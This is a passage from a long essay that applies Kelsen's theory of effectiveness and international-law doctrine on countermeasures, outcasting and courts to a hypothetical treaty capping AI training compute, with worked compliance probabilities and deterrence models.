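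The remaining doctrine concerns title to territory. In 1898 Spain ceded the Philippines to the United States, which believed the cession included the small island of Palmas. The arbitrator Max Huber awarded the island to the Netherlands in 1928 because the Dutch had exercised authority there continuously and peacefully. As in Kelsen's principle, facts have legal consequences, but here the consequence is title to land. Control doesn't always give a state title, since under modern international law a state gains no title to land it conquers.

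### How much is "by and large"?

Kelsen never said what rate of obedience a legal order needs, and it is not clear what anyone would count to measure it. A shopper who passes a hundred shelves without stealing might have obeyed the law against theft a hundred times, or once. A 95 per cent rate of obedience therefore means little until someone defines what counts as one occasion to obey.

This may not matter much for Kelsen's purposes. By 1925 nobody seriously doubted whose law was in force in Russia, and many useful ideas are imprecise. It becomes a problem in contested cases such as Rhodesia, whose white minority government unlawfully declared independence from Britain in 1965. In July 1968 the Privy Council in London, then the highest court for British territories overseas, denied that the regime was lawful, noting that Britain was still trying to regain control. Two months later, Rhodesia's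 own appeal judges accepted the regime as the lawful government. Obedience inside the country had hardly changed between the two rulings. The judges disagreed about how much weight to give that obedience against Britain's claim, and a numerical threshold for obedience would not have resolved their disagreement.

### Does Kelsen derive an "ought" from an "is"?

David Hume pointed out that premises which only describe the world cannot yield a conclusion about what anyone ought to do. Kelsen accepted this, and he set out his own argument so as to respect it:

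1. People ought to behave according to the constitution that is actually established and effective.
2. This constitution is actually established and effective.
3. Therefore people ought to behave according to the legal order based on it.

The logic is sound, since the first premise already contains an "ought". But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this "ought" seems to add very little to the facts, because the content of a basic norm follows entirely from what people in a country actually do. When they begin to obey a republic instead of a king, the norm changes too. Patrono goes further and says that the basic norm is just the general idea that those in power have legal authority to rule, so it coincides with effectiveness.

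Kelsen could reply that nobody has to presuppose the basic norm. An anarchist can look at the same facts and see only some people exercising power over others. Anyone who does treat the law as binding must be assuming something that the facts alone don't supply. This answers the charge of bad logic, but it doesn't explain why anyone should presuppose a basic norm only for effective orders. *Recht en vrede bij Hans Kelsen* raises the possibility that the theory tacitly relies on the value of social peace. That would be a sensible reason to prefer an order that people actually follow, but Kelsen wanted a theory of law free of such values.

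### Hart's and Raz's criticisms

Hart thought the basic norm was unnecessary. If British courts and officials treat acts of Parliament as law, they share a rule for identifying law, which Hart called a rule of recognition. This rule exists as a social practice that anyone can observe. Hart found it mystifying to add a further rule that this rule ought to be obeyed.

But he kept the requirement of effectiveness. He thought a legal system needs both acceptance by officials and a population that generally obeys its valid rules. His version is simpler than Kelsen's and reaches the same result in most cases, including successful revolutions.

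The Israeli legal philosopher Joseph Raz thought part of Kelsen's idea of the basic norm was worth keeping. Kelsen had remarked that even an anarchist could teach law and describe it as a system of valid rules. Raz called such a professor's statements "detached". His example was a Catholic priest who is an expert in Jewish law and can explain what it requires by arguing as if he accepted its basic norm. A lawyer in Hangzhou can likewise tell Alibaba what an American export rule requires without thinking that the rule deserves obedience.

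Raz rejected Kelsen's claim that all rules which go back to one basic norm belong to one legal system. Australia's constitution, for example, took effect through a British act of 1900, so Kelsen's test would seem to place Australian statutes in the British legal system, though nobody now thinks they belong there. Raz also doubted that every rule of a system must go back to the same basic norm. These are serious faults in Kelsen's account of where one legal system ends and another begins, but they don't undermine his claim, which Hart shared, that a legal order must be effective to exist.

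### An AI treaty on its first day

A new statute is valid before anyone has had a chance to obey it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, because it belongs to a legal order that people already follow. The same can be true of a treaty. Suppose several governments agree to cap training runs at 10^26 FLOP, and the treaty takes effect on 1 January. The cap is law between them from that day, even if none of them has inspected a data centre or passed a statute, because international law already requires states to keep their agreements.

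In Kelsen's theory, that rule comes from the long practice of states and rests on the basic norm of international law, roughly that states ought to behave as they have customarily behaved. He would ask whether international law works on the whole, and it very probably does. Airlines cross foreign airspace every day on terms that governments have agreed, and embassies operate safely in hostile countries. The American lawyer Louis Henkin observed that almost all nations keep almost all of their obligations almost all of the time.

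A sceptic can answer that Henkin counted easy rules along with hard ones, and that strong states break the rules that most damage their interests. This suggests that the general record of obedience is a poor guide to whether states would obey a training cap, which would require the leading AI powers to give up something they want very much. It doesn't show that a cap would lack validity, since validity depends on the legal order as a whole.

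A cap that is effective in Kelsen's sense may still not keep anyone safe. His test treats punishment as a substitute for obedience, so if all twenty developers exceeded a cap and paid the fine, the cap would count as effective. If nineteen complied and one exceeded it every year without consequences, the cap would not be effective on Burazin's reading, because nobody applied it to the violations. Yet the second case is probably safer, because twenty oversized models are more dangerous than one, and a fine does not remove a model that a developer has already trained and perhaps copied.

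### Twenty developers

Suppose that a cap applies to twenty developers, and that each has a 5 per cent chance of breaking it in any given year, independently of the others. On average, 95 per cent of them comply. Few legal rules do as well, and no lawyer would doubt the cap's validity on the ground that too few developers obeyed it. But a year without any breach requires all twenty to comply, and the chance of that is

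0.95^20 ≈ 0.36.

At least one developer breaks the cap in almost two years out of three. The chance of five years in a row without a breach is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance of a year without a breach, each developer's chance of breaking the cap would have to fall from 5 per cent to about 0.26 per cent.

Counting training runs instead of developers makes compliance look better without making anyone safer. If 20 developers each carry out 50 runs a year and one run in a thousand breaks the cap on average, 99.9 per cent of runs are lawful. But the chance of a year with no violations across all 1,000 runs is 0.999^1000, or only about 37 per cent.

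For the same average compliance rate, a clean year is less likely when some developers are riskier than others. If nineteen of them never broke the cap and one always did, average compliance would again be 95 per cent, but there would never be a clean year. For independent developers with an average breach rate of 5 per cent, the chance of a clean year is highest, at 36 per cent, when all are equally likely to breach.

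Independence is a strong assumption, since developers watch each other closely. At one extreme, all twenty might break the cap together in one year out of twenty and comply in the rest. Average compliance would still be 95 per cent, and nineteen years in twenty would have no breaches, but the remaining year would be very bad. A race could produce a pattern between independence and this extreme if one developer's breach gave its rivals a reason to follow.

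How much the 36 per cent figure matters depends on what a single breach can do. If one forbidden training run would certainly cause a disaster, the yearly chance of disaster is 64 per cent, and 95 per cent compliance is close to useless. If a breach only sometimes leads to disaster, the risk falls accordingly:

| Chance that a given breach causes a disaster | Chance of at least one disaster in a year | Chance of at least one in ten years |
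|---|---|---|
| 100% | 64% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 40% | 99% |
| 10% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

In the last row, the twenty developers commit one breach a year on average and each breach carries a 1 per cent risk of disaster, so the yearly risk is about 1 per cent. Halving the number of breaches would roughly halve that risk, while the chance of a year with no breaches hardly matters. Over a decade the risk is nearly one in ten, far more than most people would accept if the disaster could kill millions. The cap would still be valid law throughout.

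Occasional breaches of many other duties in an AI treaty would matter less, because the total harm is just the sum of the harm from each breach. Suppose developers must notify a regulator before each large run, and a developer that forgets creates a week of extra work for the regulator. With the same twenty developers and the same 5 per cent chance, the regulator loses a week a year on average. It loses nothing in some years and two or three weeks in others, and it can plan for that. A penalty that cut the breach rate to 4 per cent would save a fifth of the lost time. For a duty of this kind, 95 per cent compliance prevents about 95 per cent of the harm, so a treaty body with few inspectors would do better to send them to check the cap.

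## Sanctions that states impose on one another

If each of twenty developers has a 5 per cent chance of breaking a training cap in any year, at least one will break it in most years. Reducing each developer's chance to a fraction of a per cent probably requires some fear of consequences. Because no police force has authority over states, other governments have to create that fear through countermeasures or outcasting, which means excluding the violator from the benefits of cooperation.

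### Countermeasures

A state takes a countermeasure when it suspends a legal duty it owes to the violator. This would normally be illegal, but international law excuses it because it responds to the violator's own breach. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the main statement of the rules in articles 49 to 54 of its *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*. The articles are not a treaty, and the UN General Assembly only took note of them and commended them to governments (Tams 2002), but courts often cite them as evidence of what the law is.

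Suppose Canada and Japan have both joined a treaty capping training runs, and the Canadian government ignores a run in Alberta that exceeds the cap. Japan wants to respond by barring Canadian airlines from Tokyo, which would normally violate an air agreement between the two countries. It would have to go through these steps:

1. **Be right about the breach.** The commentary by the International Law Commission (2001) warns that a state acting on its own assessment does so at its own risk. If the Alberta run was in fact below the cap, Japan has broken the air agreement without an excuse.
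2. **Call on Canada to comply.** Canada has to stop the violation and repair the harm.
3. **Give notice and offer to negotiate.** Japan may take urgent measures before giving notice, such as a temporary freeze on assets that Canada could otherwise withdraw within hours.
4. **Keep the measure proportionate.** It has to be commensurate with the injury, taking into account how serious the breach was and which rights are at stake.
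5. **Respect the absolute limits.** Japan may not use or threaten force, violate fundamental human rights or detain Canadian diplomats. It also has to follow any procedure the two countries have already agreed for settling such disputes.
6. **Stop when Canada complies.** Japan must also suspend its measures if the violation has ended and a court with power to bind both countries has the case, unless Canada obstructs the proceedings.

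Courts apply the fourth step loosely. In 1978 France refused to let the American airline Pan Am switch to a different aircraft in London on its flights from the west coast to Paris. The United States responded with an order stopping Air France's flights to Los Angeles. Arbitrators upheld the order, although it was economically harsher than France's refusal, because they also weighed the principle at stake. In a later case, however, a court rejected the response to a broken treaty. Hungary had abandoned a dam project on the Danube that it had agreed to build with Czechoslovakia, and Czechoslovakia then diverted the river. In 1997 the International Court of Justice held that Hungary had broken the treaty but that the diversion was disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of the water.

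Japan doesn't have to respond in kind by training an oversized model of its own. Doing so would add to the danger. It would also be hard to reconcile with the rule that countermeasures should be reversible as far as possible, because a developer keeps what it learns from a training run.

Much of the pressure states put on one another needs no such excuse. If Japan cancels a voluntary aid programme or refuses to sell something that no agreement obliges it to sell, the act is unfriendly but lawful. Lawyers call this retorsion, and none of the six steps applies to it. A refusal to export advanced chips might count as retorsion, depending on which trade agreements the two countries have signed. It can be hard to tell whether a measure breaks a rule. When European countries banned Argentine imports in 1982 over the invasion of the Falkland Islands, other governments disputed whether a security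 exception in world trade law covered the ban.

The main weakness of countermeasures for AI is that the Commission allows states to use them only to induce compliance, not to punish. If Canada shuts down the Alberta model and makes reparation, Japan has to let the airlines back in, even if the developer has kept a secret copy that nobody can find. A government that expects pressure to end once it complies may decide that a breach is worth trying.

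### Which states may respond

Only a state injured by a breach has a clear right to take countermeasures. In a dispute over landing rights the victim is obvious, but a training run in Alberta may harm no particular state, at least at first. Article 42 largely solves this problem by treating every party as injured if the breach of a shared duty radically changes the position of all the others. The standard example is a disarmament treaty, since one member's secret rearmament undermines everyone else's reason for restraint. A training cap works in much the same way, so each party could probably respond in its own right. A late report to the treaty body would be harder to fit under this rule.

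It is less clear whether states with only a general interest in compliance may impose sanctions, though some have. In 1986 the United States suspended South African Airways' landing rights over apartheid, contrary to a 1947 aviation agreement. In 1998 Britain stopped Yugoslav flights without the required year's notice, saying that President Milosevic's government had forfeited its right to notice because of his human rights record. But the International Law Commission found such practice "limited and rather embryonic", and some of the governments involved had relied on other legal grounds. Article 54 therefore leaves the question open by preserving the right to take "lawful measures" without saying which measures are lawful.

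States have increasingly imposed sanctions over breaches that did not directly injure them. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the G7 countries and the European Union blocked roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, though few of them had suffered any direct injury. Governments seldom cite countermeasures as their legal ground, so the law on whether uninjured states may take them is still unsettled. An AI treaty could settle the question among its members with a clause allowing any party to respond to any serious breach.

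### Outcasting and the ozone treaty

In *Outcasting*, Hathaway and Shapiro (2011) respond to the objection that international law cannot be law because nobody enforces it by force. They point out that medieval Iceland had laws and courts but no police. A man who didn't pay his fine became a lesser outlaw and had to leave the country. If he stayed, he became a full outlaw, whom anyone could kill and nobody could shelter. In a cold country with few resources, losing the help of one's neighbours was a serious threat in itself. Modern states usually punish one another only by exclusion.

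Hathaway and Shapiro treat countermeasures as the simplest form of outcasting, in which a wronged state withholds the same kind of benefit that it lost. This works for landing rights but not for the ozone layer, because a country that retaliated by releasing more ozone-destroying chemicals would also harm itself. States can solve this by attaching a private benefit to the treaty that members give each other and withhold from everyone else.

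The Montreal Protocol of 1987 uses trade restrictions to enforce its rules. Its members must limit and eventually end their production and use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in refrigerators and aerosol cans, and of other chemicals that destroy ozone. They may trade these chemicals with each other but must ban imports from and exports to non-members, so a country outside the treaty loses suppliers and customers. Members can also collectively suspend a violator's trading rights. Every member must then stop trading the chemicals with the violator, including members that would rather continue.

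Every UN member state has joined the Protocol, partly because the trade limits made staying out expensive. Joining was also becoming cheaper at the time, because rich members paid poorer ones to switch and chemical companies soon had substitutes to sell.

An AI treaty could bar members from selling advanced chips to non-members. A country that wanted to build data centres would then have a strong reason to join and something to lose by cheating. The ban would work best against countries that cannot make such chips themselves.

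Hathaway and Shapiro acknowledge that outcasting works only if someone detects the violation and there are benefits to withdraw. They give the example of Burma, which was already so isolated by 2011 that other states had few benefits left to withdraw. North Korea illustrates the same problem. The International Atomic Energy Agency suspended its technical assistance to the country in 1994, but North Korea still tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

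Exclusion also hurts the states that impose it, especially when the excluded state has a large economy. Antigua, for instance, had not used its right, granted by a trade tribunal, to retaliate against the United States, which supplied more than half of its imports. If the country that designs most of the world's advanced chips violated an AI treaty, its partners would hesitate to exclude it.

One advantage of outcasting is that it often doesn't require the outcast's cooperation. A country that refuses to sell chips only has to keep refusing, whereas a port that forbids an unsafe ship to sail may have to seize the ship if the captain ignores the order.

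### Do states need punishment or help?

Some scholars think the attention to sanctions is misplaced. *The New Sovereignty* (1995), by the American lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, argues that states comply with most treaties most of the time without being threatened. Governments negotiate treaties to suit their interests, and following an existing rule saves them from repeatedly recalculating those interests. When they fall short, it is usually because the text is ambiguous, they lack the money or staff to comply, or the change takes longer than expected. Chayes and Chayes recommended openness, discussion and practical help, and regarded sanctions as costly and rarely effective.

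The Montreal Protocol offers some evidence that penalties alone are not enough when a state can't afford to comply. Russia admitted in 1995 that it would miss the deadline for ending CFC production. The other members restricted its CFC exports, but foreign donors also helped pay to close the factories, and production ended in 2000. Russia's industry was in very poor condition, and a larger penalty would not have helped it build a replacement plant.

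George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996) that compliance might be high mainly because governments sign treaties that require little of them. A treaty's effect is the difference between what states do under it and what they would have done without it, which the three called the depth of cooperation. If a treaty capped training runs at 10^28 FLOP in a year when nobody planned one above 10^27, every developer would comply without changing anything. Lowering the cap to 10^26 would achieve far more, but it would also give every developer a reason to cheat. Deeper treaties therefore tend to need stronger enforcement.

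Downs and his colleagues have the better argument about a strict training cap, because developers would be strongly tempted to break it. Chayes and Chayes are more persuasive about the duties that accompany the cap, such as reporting. A small country might fail to report a data centre because it has no engineers to inspect the site, and two governments might honestly disagree about whether three related models came from one training run. Threatening these governments would be a poor way to get accurate reports.

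### When the loss of cooperation is enough

Game theory can show roughly when states can keep a deep agreement without a higher authority to enforce it. Suppose two governments decide each year whether to respect a cap. Each gets a benefit of R = 3 in every year that both respect it. A government that breaks it alone gets T = 5 that year, because its developers gain a lead. The other government then abandons the agreement for good, and the government that broke it gets only P = 1 in every later year. The numbers are arbitrary, though they are the same ones the political scientist Robert Axelrod made famous in his computer tournaments.

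The result depends on how much a government cares about the future. Let w be the weight it puts on next year relative to this one, so that w = 0.9 means a benefit next year counts for 90 per cent as much as the same benefit today. The two choices are then worth

complying: 3 + 3w + 3w² + … = 3/(1 − w)

breaching: 5 + w + w² + … = 5 + w/(1 − w).

Complying is at least as good when

w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

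Most governments probably care about next year at least half as much as this one, so the threat of losing the agreement would be enough to make them comply in this example. If a government cares 90% as much about next year as this one (w = 0.9), complying is worth 30 and breaching is worth 14.

This result relies on the breacher being worse off afterwards. With many agreements that is reasonable, since a country that breaks a trade deal soon faces tariffs of its own. An AI breach might be different, because a developer that gets ahead may use its best model to build the next one and stay ahead. The breacher's later payoff P then rises, and so does the weight on the future that compliance requires:

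| Breacher's yearly benefit afterwards (P) | Smallest weight on the future that sustains compliance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 |
| 2.5 | 0.80 |
| 3 | No weight below 1 |

In the last row, the breacher does as well after the agreement collapses as it did while the agreement held, and it keeps the extra gain from the first year. With w = 0.9, breaching is worth 32 and complying is worth 30. More patience would not make complying the better choice, so the other government's threat to walk away no longer deters a breach.

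Slow detection also weakens the threat. If a breach goes unnoticed for two years, and the breacher collects its payoff of 5 in each, the required weight in the original game rises from 0.5 to about 0.71, because w² must now reach 0.5. A stricter cap can have a similar effect. If it raises the temptation T from 5 to 9 and leaves the other payoffs unchanged, the required weight rises to 0.75. This is a numerical example of the argument made by Downs and his colleagues.

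### How large a sanction has to be

When the threat of losing the agreement isn't enough to deter a breach, other states have to add a sanction. Let G be what a government gains from a breach, S the loss the sanction would impose on it, and p the chance that others detect the breach. In ordinary law enforcement, the expected sanction pS has to be at least as large as G. With G = 10 and p = 0.5, S has to be at least 20, because the violator has an even chance of going undetected.

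AI adds another way to escape. A model trained in breach of the cap might help its owner defend against sabotage, design chips that it could no longer import, or threaten the states that planned to impose the sanction. Let q be the chance that the breach itself disables the sanction in some such way. The condition becomes

p(1 − q)S ≥ G.

If q = 0.5, S has to be 40 instead of 20, and if q = 0.9, it has to be 200. If q = 1, no sanction works, however severe.

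In practice S has a ceiling, since states can't withhold more trade than they have. If the largest penalty they can impose is 30 and q is 0.5, they need at least a two-thirds chance of detecting the breach. If q is 0.7, even certain detection would not be enough. Acting early then helps more than threatening a larger penalty, because a half-trained model gives its owner much less protection than a finished one.

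The law of countermeasures requires a response commensurate with the injury, which may be too small to deter a breach. Suppose a violator gains 10 from a breach that harms everyone else by 10. A commensurate response would be about 10, but if the probability of punishment (p) is 0.5, deterrence requires at least 20. A tribunal that took the risk of disaster seriously might accept a much heavier response, but a violator could hope that it wouldn't. States would do better to write the penalties into the treaty. The 2001 articles allow this, because special rules agreed between states take precedence over them.

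The formula also assumes that states will carry out their threats. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, argues that they probably would, because leaders worried enough to restrain their own developers would likely be worried enough to punish another country's. That seems right when the agreement is signed, but ten years later their successors may be less worried, and they will know what the sanctions would cost their own exporters.

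### What one draft agreement would allow

The most detailed proposal of this kind comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and restrict research that could lead to superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every mental task). They expect the halt to last decades if necessary, and say that the political will for it does not exist.

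*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published online alongside the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, details a system of enforcement that begins with export controls. These would keep chips and chip-making equipment away from countries outside the agreement. If a country worked towards superintelligence anyway, members would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions and could escalate to whatever else might disrupt the project.

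A party that suspects another of cheating first asks for an explanation. The other party has 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it. If that fails, the matter goes to a council of 15 states, which can order extra monitoring, require the violator to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the text calls Protective Actions. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats but no veto, so a majority could find against any of them. Scher and colleagues instead propose starting with a council of two, the United States and China. A council of two is quicker to set up, but if either member is the suspect, a majority would need the suspect's own vote.

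The treaty deals with non-members much as the Montreal Protocol does, but more harshly. Members must by default refuse to sell them AI chips or the machines that make them. A party may withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it must first hand over or disable its large chip clusters. The drafters evidently wanted to prevent a repeat of 2003, when North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without having to surrender anything.

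Protective Actions go well beyond outcasting and include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips, and military strikes on data centres. Any single party may take them on "credible evidence" that someone is developing superintelligence in violation of the treaty, whether or not the target has joined. The action must be necessary, proportionate and normally a last resort, and the party must state publicly what would make it stop. Other parties agree not to retaliate. The council reviews the action but doesn't have to approve it beforehand, so a state could bomb a data centre based on its own reading of the evidence and defend the decision later.

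The use of force also has the weakest legal basis. The rules on countermeasures exclude force, so the drafters rely on article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". A training run is not an armed attack on any ordinary reading. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and argued that it was preventing a future attack, the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike. Parties to the AI treaty, unlike non-parties, would at least have agreed to the risk in advance, but states cannot simply use a treaty to exempt themselves from the Charter's ban on force.

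Scher and colleagues' plan lets existing chips keep running current AI systems under supervision. They acknowledge that a government that expelled the inspectors could immediately use those chips for training, perhaps leaving other governments too little time to respond. Keeping the chips raises q in the formula. If the chips and the factories that make them were decommissioned, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild, but everyone would lose AI they already use safely. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips and are optimistic that good monitoring and political will would be enough.

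### A violator with nuclear weapons

Neither proposal has a separate procedure for a violator with nuclear weapons, though China and the United States, the two countries at the centre of the plan, both have them. Members could threaten to bomb a data centre in a small country without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally, and the threat might be believable. The same threat against either China or the United States would carry a risk of nuclear war, so members would in practice stop at trade sanctions and covert sabotage.

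Arms control gives some idea of what to expect. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how states responded to violations of several security agreements. After inspectors confirmed that Iran had broken its nuclear obligations, the Security Council imposed sanctions, and in 2015 Iran accepted limits on its programme. Syria lost some of its rights under the Chemical Weapons Convention after using chemical weapons. But Russia blocked inspections under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, and then suspended its participation in February 2023. Within the treaty, the United States responded mainly by revoking the visas of Russian inspectors.

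The United States had already imposed heavy sanctions on Russia over Ukraine, so it had the same problem Hathaway and Shapiro saw with Burma. Both Russia and the United States said they would keep to the limits on warheads. Russia may have been telling the truth, but without inspections the Americans had more trouble checking.

States can sometimes restrain even a nuclear power. In 1962 the US Navy blockaded Cuba to stop Soviet missile shipments, and the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles, though it also obtained a secret American promise to remove missiles from Turkey. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers a milder form of mutual threat, in which rival powers hold back because each expects the others to sabotage a dangerous project. Such an arrangement could arise without a treaty, but it depends on the rivals knowing where the projects are. The paper therefore suggests early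 agreements against secrecy, such as a ban on data centres in bunkers or submarines. A threat of sabotage is probably more credible than a threat of bombing, because a damaged cooling system gives a government less reason to go to war.

### Have major powers ever given up such a weapon?

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) finds no clear case in which great powers agreed to hold back a potent military technology unless it had a ready substitute. It adds that great powers have never accepted inspections as invasive as those the International Atomic Energy Agency carries out, mostly in less powerful countries.

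The usual success stories fit the finding fairly well. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) notes that chemical and biological weapons had conventional substitutes for most military purposes. The major powers that renounced them also kept their nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention but still ran a huge secret weapons programme in breach of it. The 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere left governments free to test underground. The 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against ballistic missiles may be the closest thing to a counterexample, but those defences barely worked at the time, and the United States left the treaty in 2002.

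Advanced AI looks like a harder case than any of these. *The Tragedy of Productivity* argues that nearly every advance in civilian AI also has military value, so a government that gave up the military race would still face the economic one. A model that can write software, design drugs and plan a military campaign also has no obvious substitute.

The finding covers only a few cases, however, and in most of them leaders believed that the weapon endangered their enemies more than themselves. Some people believe that superintelligence would endanger whoever built it. Suppose a leader thinks a breach has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster worth −50 and otherwise brings the usual benefit of 5. The expected benefit in the first year is

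0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (−50) = −0.5,

which is worse than the 3 from complying. That leader needs no sanction, provided he trusts the other side to hold back too. If he expects a rival to build the system anyway, his own restraint no longer prevents the disaster, and the temptation returns. Scher and colleagues mention that Elon Musk has explained his part in the race in roughly this way.

In this example, a leader is no longer tempted to breach the rules if he thinks the chance of disaster is above about 3.6 per cent. A leader who puts the chance at 1 per cent still expects to gain about 4.5 from a breach and would need deterring. So sanctions matter most against the government that is least convinced of the danger. If that government also has nuclear weapons and makes its own chips, the others have very little to threaten it with.

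## What an international court could do without its own police

Before states can punish a breach, they have to decide that one occurred, and without a court each state decides for itself. Hans Kelsen thought this was the most serious defect in international law. In *Peace through Law* (1944), published while the Allies were planning the United Nations, he proposed a court that could decide any dispute between member states, even without the accused state's consent. He would have preferred a world state with its own police, but he knew governments would refuse one, so he wanted to start with a court.

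### Kelsen's court

Kelsen's draft charter provided for an Assembly, a Council of the great powers, a Secretariat and a Court of 17 judges. In a chapter of Bergsmo and Buis (2018), *Philosophical Foundations of International Criminal Law*, Jochen von Bernstorff describes how they would work together. A state that believed another had unlawfully used force would take the case to the Court, and the Council could do so too. The Council could impose economic or military sanctions only after the Court had found a violation, and only in line with that finding. Member states would carry out the sanctions under the supervision of an administrative body.

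Under an AI treaty built this way, if American intelligence believed that a Chinese developer had exceeded the training cap, the United States would have to persuade the judges before it could cut off chips to China.

Kelsen also wanted the Court to try individuals. An annex to his charter allowed it to punish officials who had broken the charter on their state's behalf, and required member states to hand them over. But he exempted the officials of states with seats on the Council. If an AI treaty copied these rules, a Norwegian minister who knowingly allowed a forbidden run could stand trial, but an American or Chinese minister could not. The developer's chief executive could not be tried either, because she doesn't act for a state.

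His case for starting with a court runs roughly as follows:

1. Self-help fails because each side judges its own case.
2. Legal systems acquire courts before they acquire legislatures and police.
3. States will accept a judge sooner than a ruler.
4. Therefore a court with compulsory jurisdiction should come first.

### Is self-help hopeless without a judge?

The claim about self-help is the most convincing of the three because self-help leaves out an unbiased decision on whether someone broke the law. Kelsen (1943), in *Compulsory Adjudication of International Disputes*, called that decision the most important stage of any legal procedure.

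Kelsen exaggerated the need for a court, though. In 1943 he wrote that without one, progress towards law and order "will be slow indeed". A year later he called further progress "absolutely excluded", in a passage quoted by Tams in *World Courts as Guardians of Peace?*. The Montreal Protocol on ozone is a counterexample to the stronger claim, since its members decide collectively, without a court of their own, whether one of them has broken the rules. States need some agreed way to settle whether a breach occurred. A court's advantage over a committee of governments is that its judges are not supposed to take instructions from the countries in dispute.

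### Did courts come first?

Kelsen's historical claim now looks weak. *Hans Kelsen, international law and the 'primitive' legal order* (Edwards, 2025) traces it to the German biologist Ernst Haeckel's idea that an embryo repeats the evolution of its species. Kelsen thought the international community was still an embryo and would go through the same stages as national legal systems. Biologists have since rejected Haeckel's law, and even if it were true, it would be weak evidence of how governments will behave. *A paz (ainda) pela jurisdição compulsória?* (Bandeira Galindo, 2014) adds that Kelsen lacked historical evidence and treated the European path to the modern state as universal.

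Kelsen needed only the weaker claim that courts can work for a long time without police, which the example of medieval Iceland supports. But an AI treaty would need a rule-making committee from the start, because a judge who must apply a compute cap of 10^26 FLOP should not lower it to 10^25.

### Will states accept a judge sooner than a ruler?

Kelsen had two reasons to think so, according to Bandeira Galindo. States normally insisted on unanimity in international bodies but already accepted majority decisions from international tribunals. They had also rarely refused to carry out an arbitral award after agreeing to arbitration.

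The great powers did nearly the opposite of what he expected, accepting a form of executive authority before a court with automatic jurisdiction. As Tams recounts, they refused to give the first world court such jurisdiction after the First World War. In 1945 the founders of the United Nations gave the Security Council power to bind every member but left the jurisdiction of the new International Court of Justice optional. The great powers probably preferred this arrangement because each of the five permanent members could veto the Council's decisions but not the Court's judgments.

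Other states have been somewhat more willing. A state can declare in advance that it accepts the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction over disputes with any other state that has done the same. *Iceland Recognizes ICJ's Compulsory Jurisdiction* (Karsu, 2026) reports that 75 states had such a declaration in force after Iceland made one in February 2026. That is about 39 per cent of the UN's 193 members. China is not among them, and neither is the United States, which withdrew its acceptance in the 1980s while Nicaragua was suing it.

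A state that declares it accepts the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice may still commit itself to little. In 2023 Canada narrowed its declaration and began to require six months' written notice before another state could sue it. *Compulsory in Name Only* (Penny, 2026) calls the change an effective withdrawal.

States have been more willing to accept compulsory jurisdiction when it covers a single subject. Bandeira Galindo cites the European Court of Human Rights, the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the International Criminal Court as examples. A state that joins one of these systems automatically accepts its jurisdiction, without a separate declaration. An AI treaty could work the same way, with a court that hears only disputes about the treaty. States are much more likely to agree to this than to the much broader jurisdiction Kelsen wanted.

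In his 1942 review of Kelsen's *Law and Peace in International Relations*, the Yale law professor Edwin Borchard observed that nations had granted compulsory jurisdiction only "within narrow legal limits". He added that most conflicts arise from economics, politics and old resentments that no court can remove. Another reviewer, Josef Kunz, thought it an illusion that anyone could "transform world history into nothing but a court procedure".

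Their objection applies to only part of an AI treaty. Given chip records and competent expert witnesses, judges could decide whether a training run exceeded 10^26 FLOP, but not whether the United States and China ought to stop racing each other. A court ruling on FLOP would not bring back a country that no longer wanted the treaty.

### What a verdict adds when others must carry it out

A court without police can still change what people do by giving its opinion, and Hadfield and Weingast (2011) explain why in *Collective Punishment*. In the model they draw on, a seller deals separately with two buyers. A boycott by one buyer hurts the seller too little to deter cheating, but a boycott by both would be enough. Each buyer has its own view of what counts as cheating, and neither wants to boycott alone.

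An institution without the power to punish can still help two buyers jointly boycott a seller who cheats one of them. It publicly classifies the seller's conduct as wrongful or acceptable, so each buyer knows that the other has heard the same answer. The buyer who wasn't cheated has a reason to join the boycott, because if she stays out, the other buyer will conclude that joint boycotts no longer work and won't help her if she is cheated later.

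A court ruling could make it much more likely that enough governments act together against an AI developer. Suppose ten governments control supplies that a developer needs, and cutting it off works only if at least eight take part. The developer has broken the cap, but each government relies on its own intelligence and has a 70 per cent chance of being convinced, independently of the others. The chance that at least eight are convinced is only about 38 per cent. Now suppose a court rules that the developer broke the cap, and each government has a 90 per cent chance of acting on the ruling. The chance that at least eight act rises to about 93 per cent.

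If a sanction needed only five governments, its chance of success without a court would already be about 95 per cent. So a verdict adds most when a sanction needs nearly every government. It adds little when one country can impose the sanction alone, or when governments agree on the facts but don't want to accept the losses that acting would bring.

The model also requires general and impartial rules, because those who punish must expect the same rules to protect them later. Kelsen's exemption for great-power officials fits poorly with this requirement, because a small country might reasonably refuse to give up trade to enforce a rule whose most powerful violators can never be put on trial.

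### The judges of the Champagne fairs

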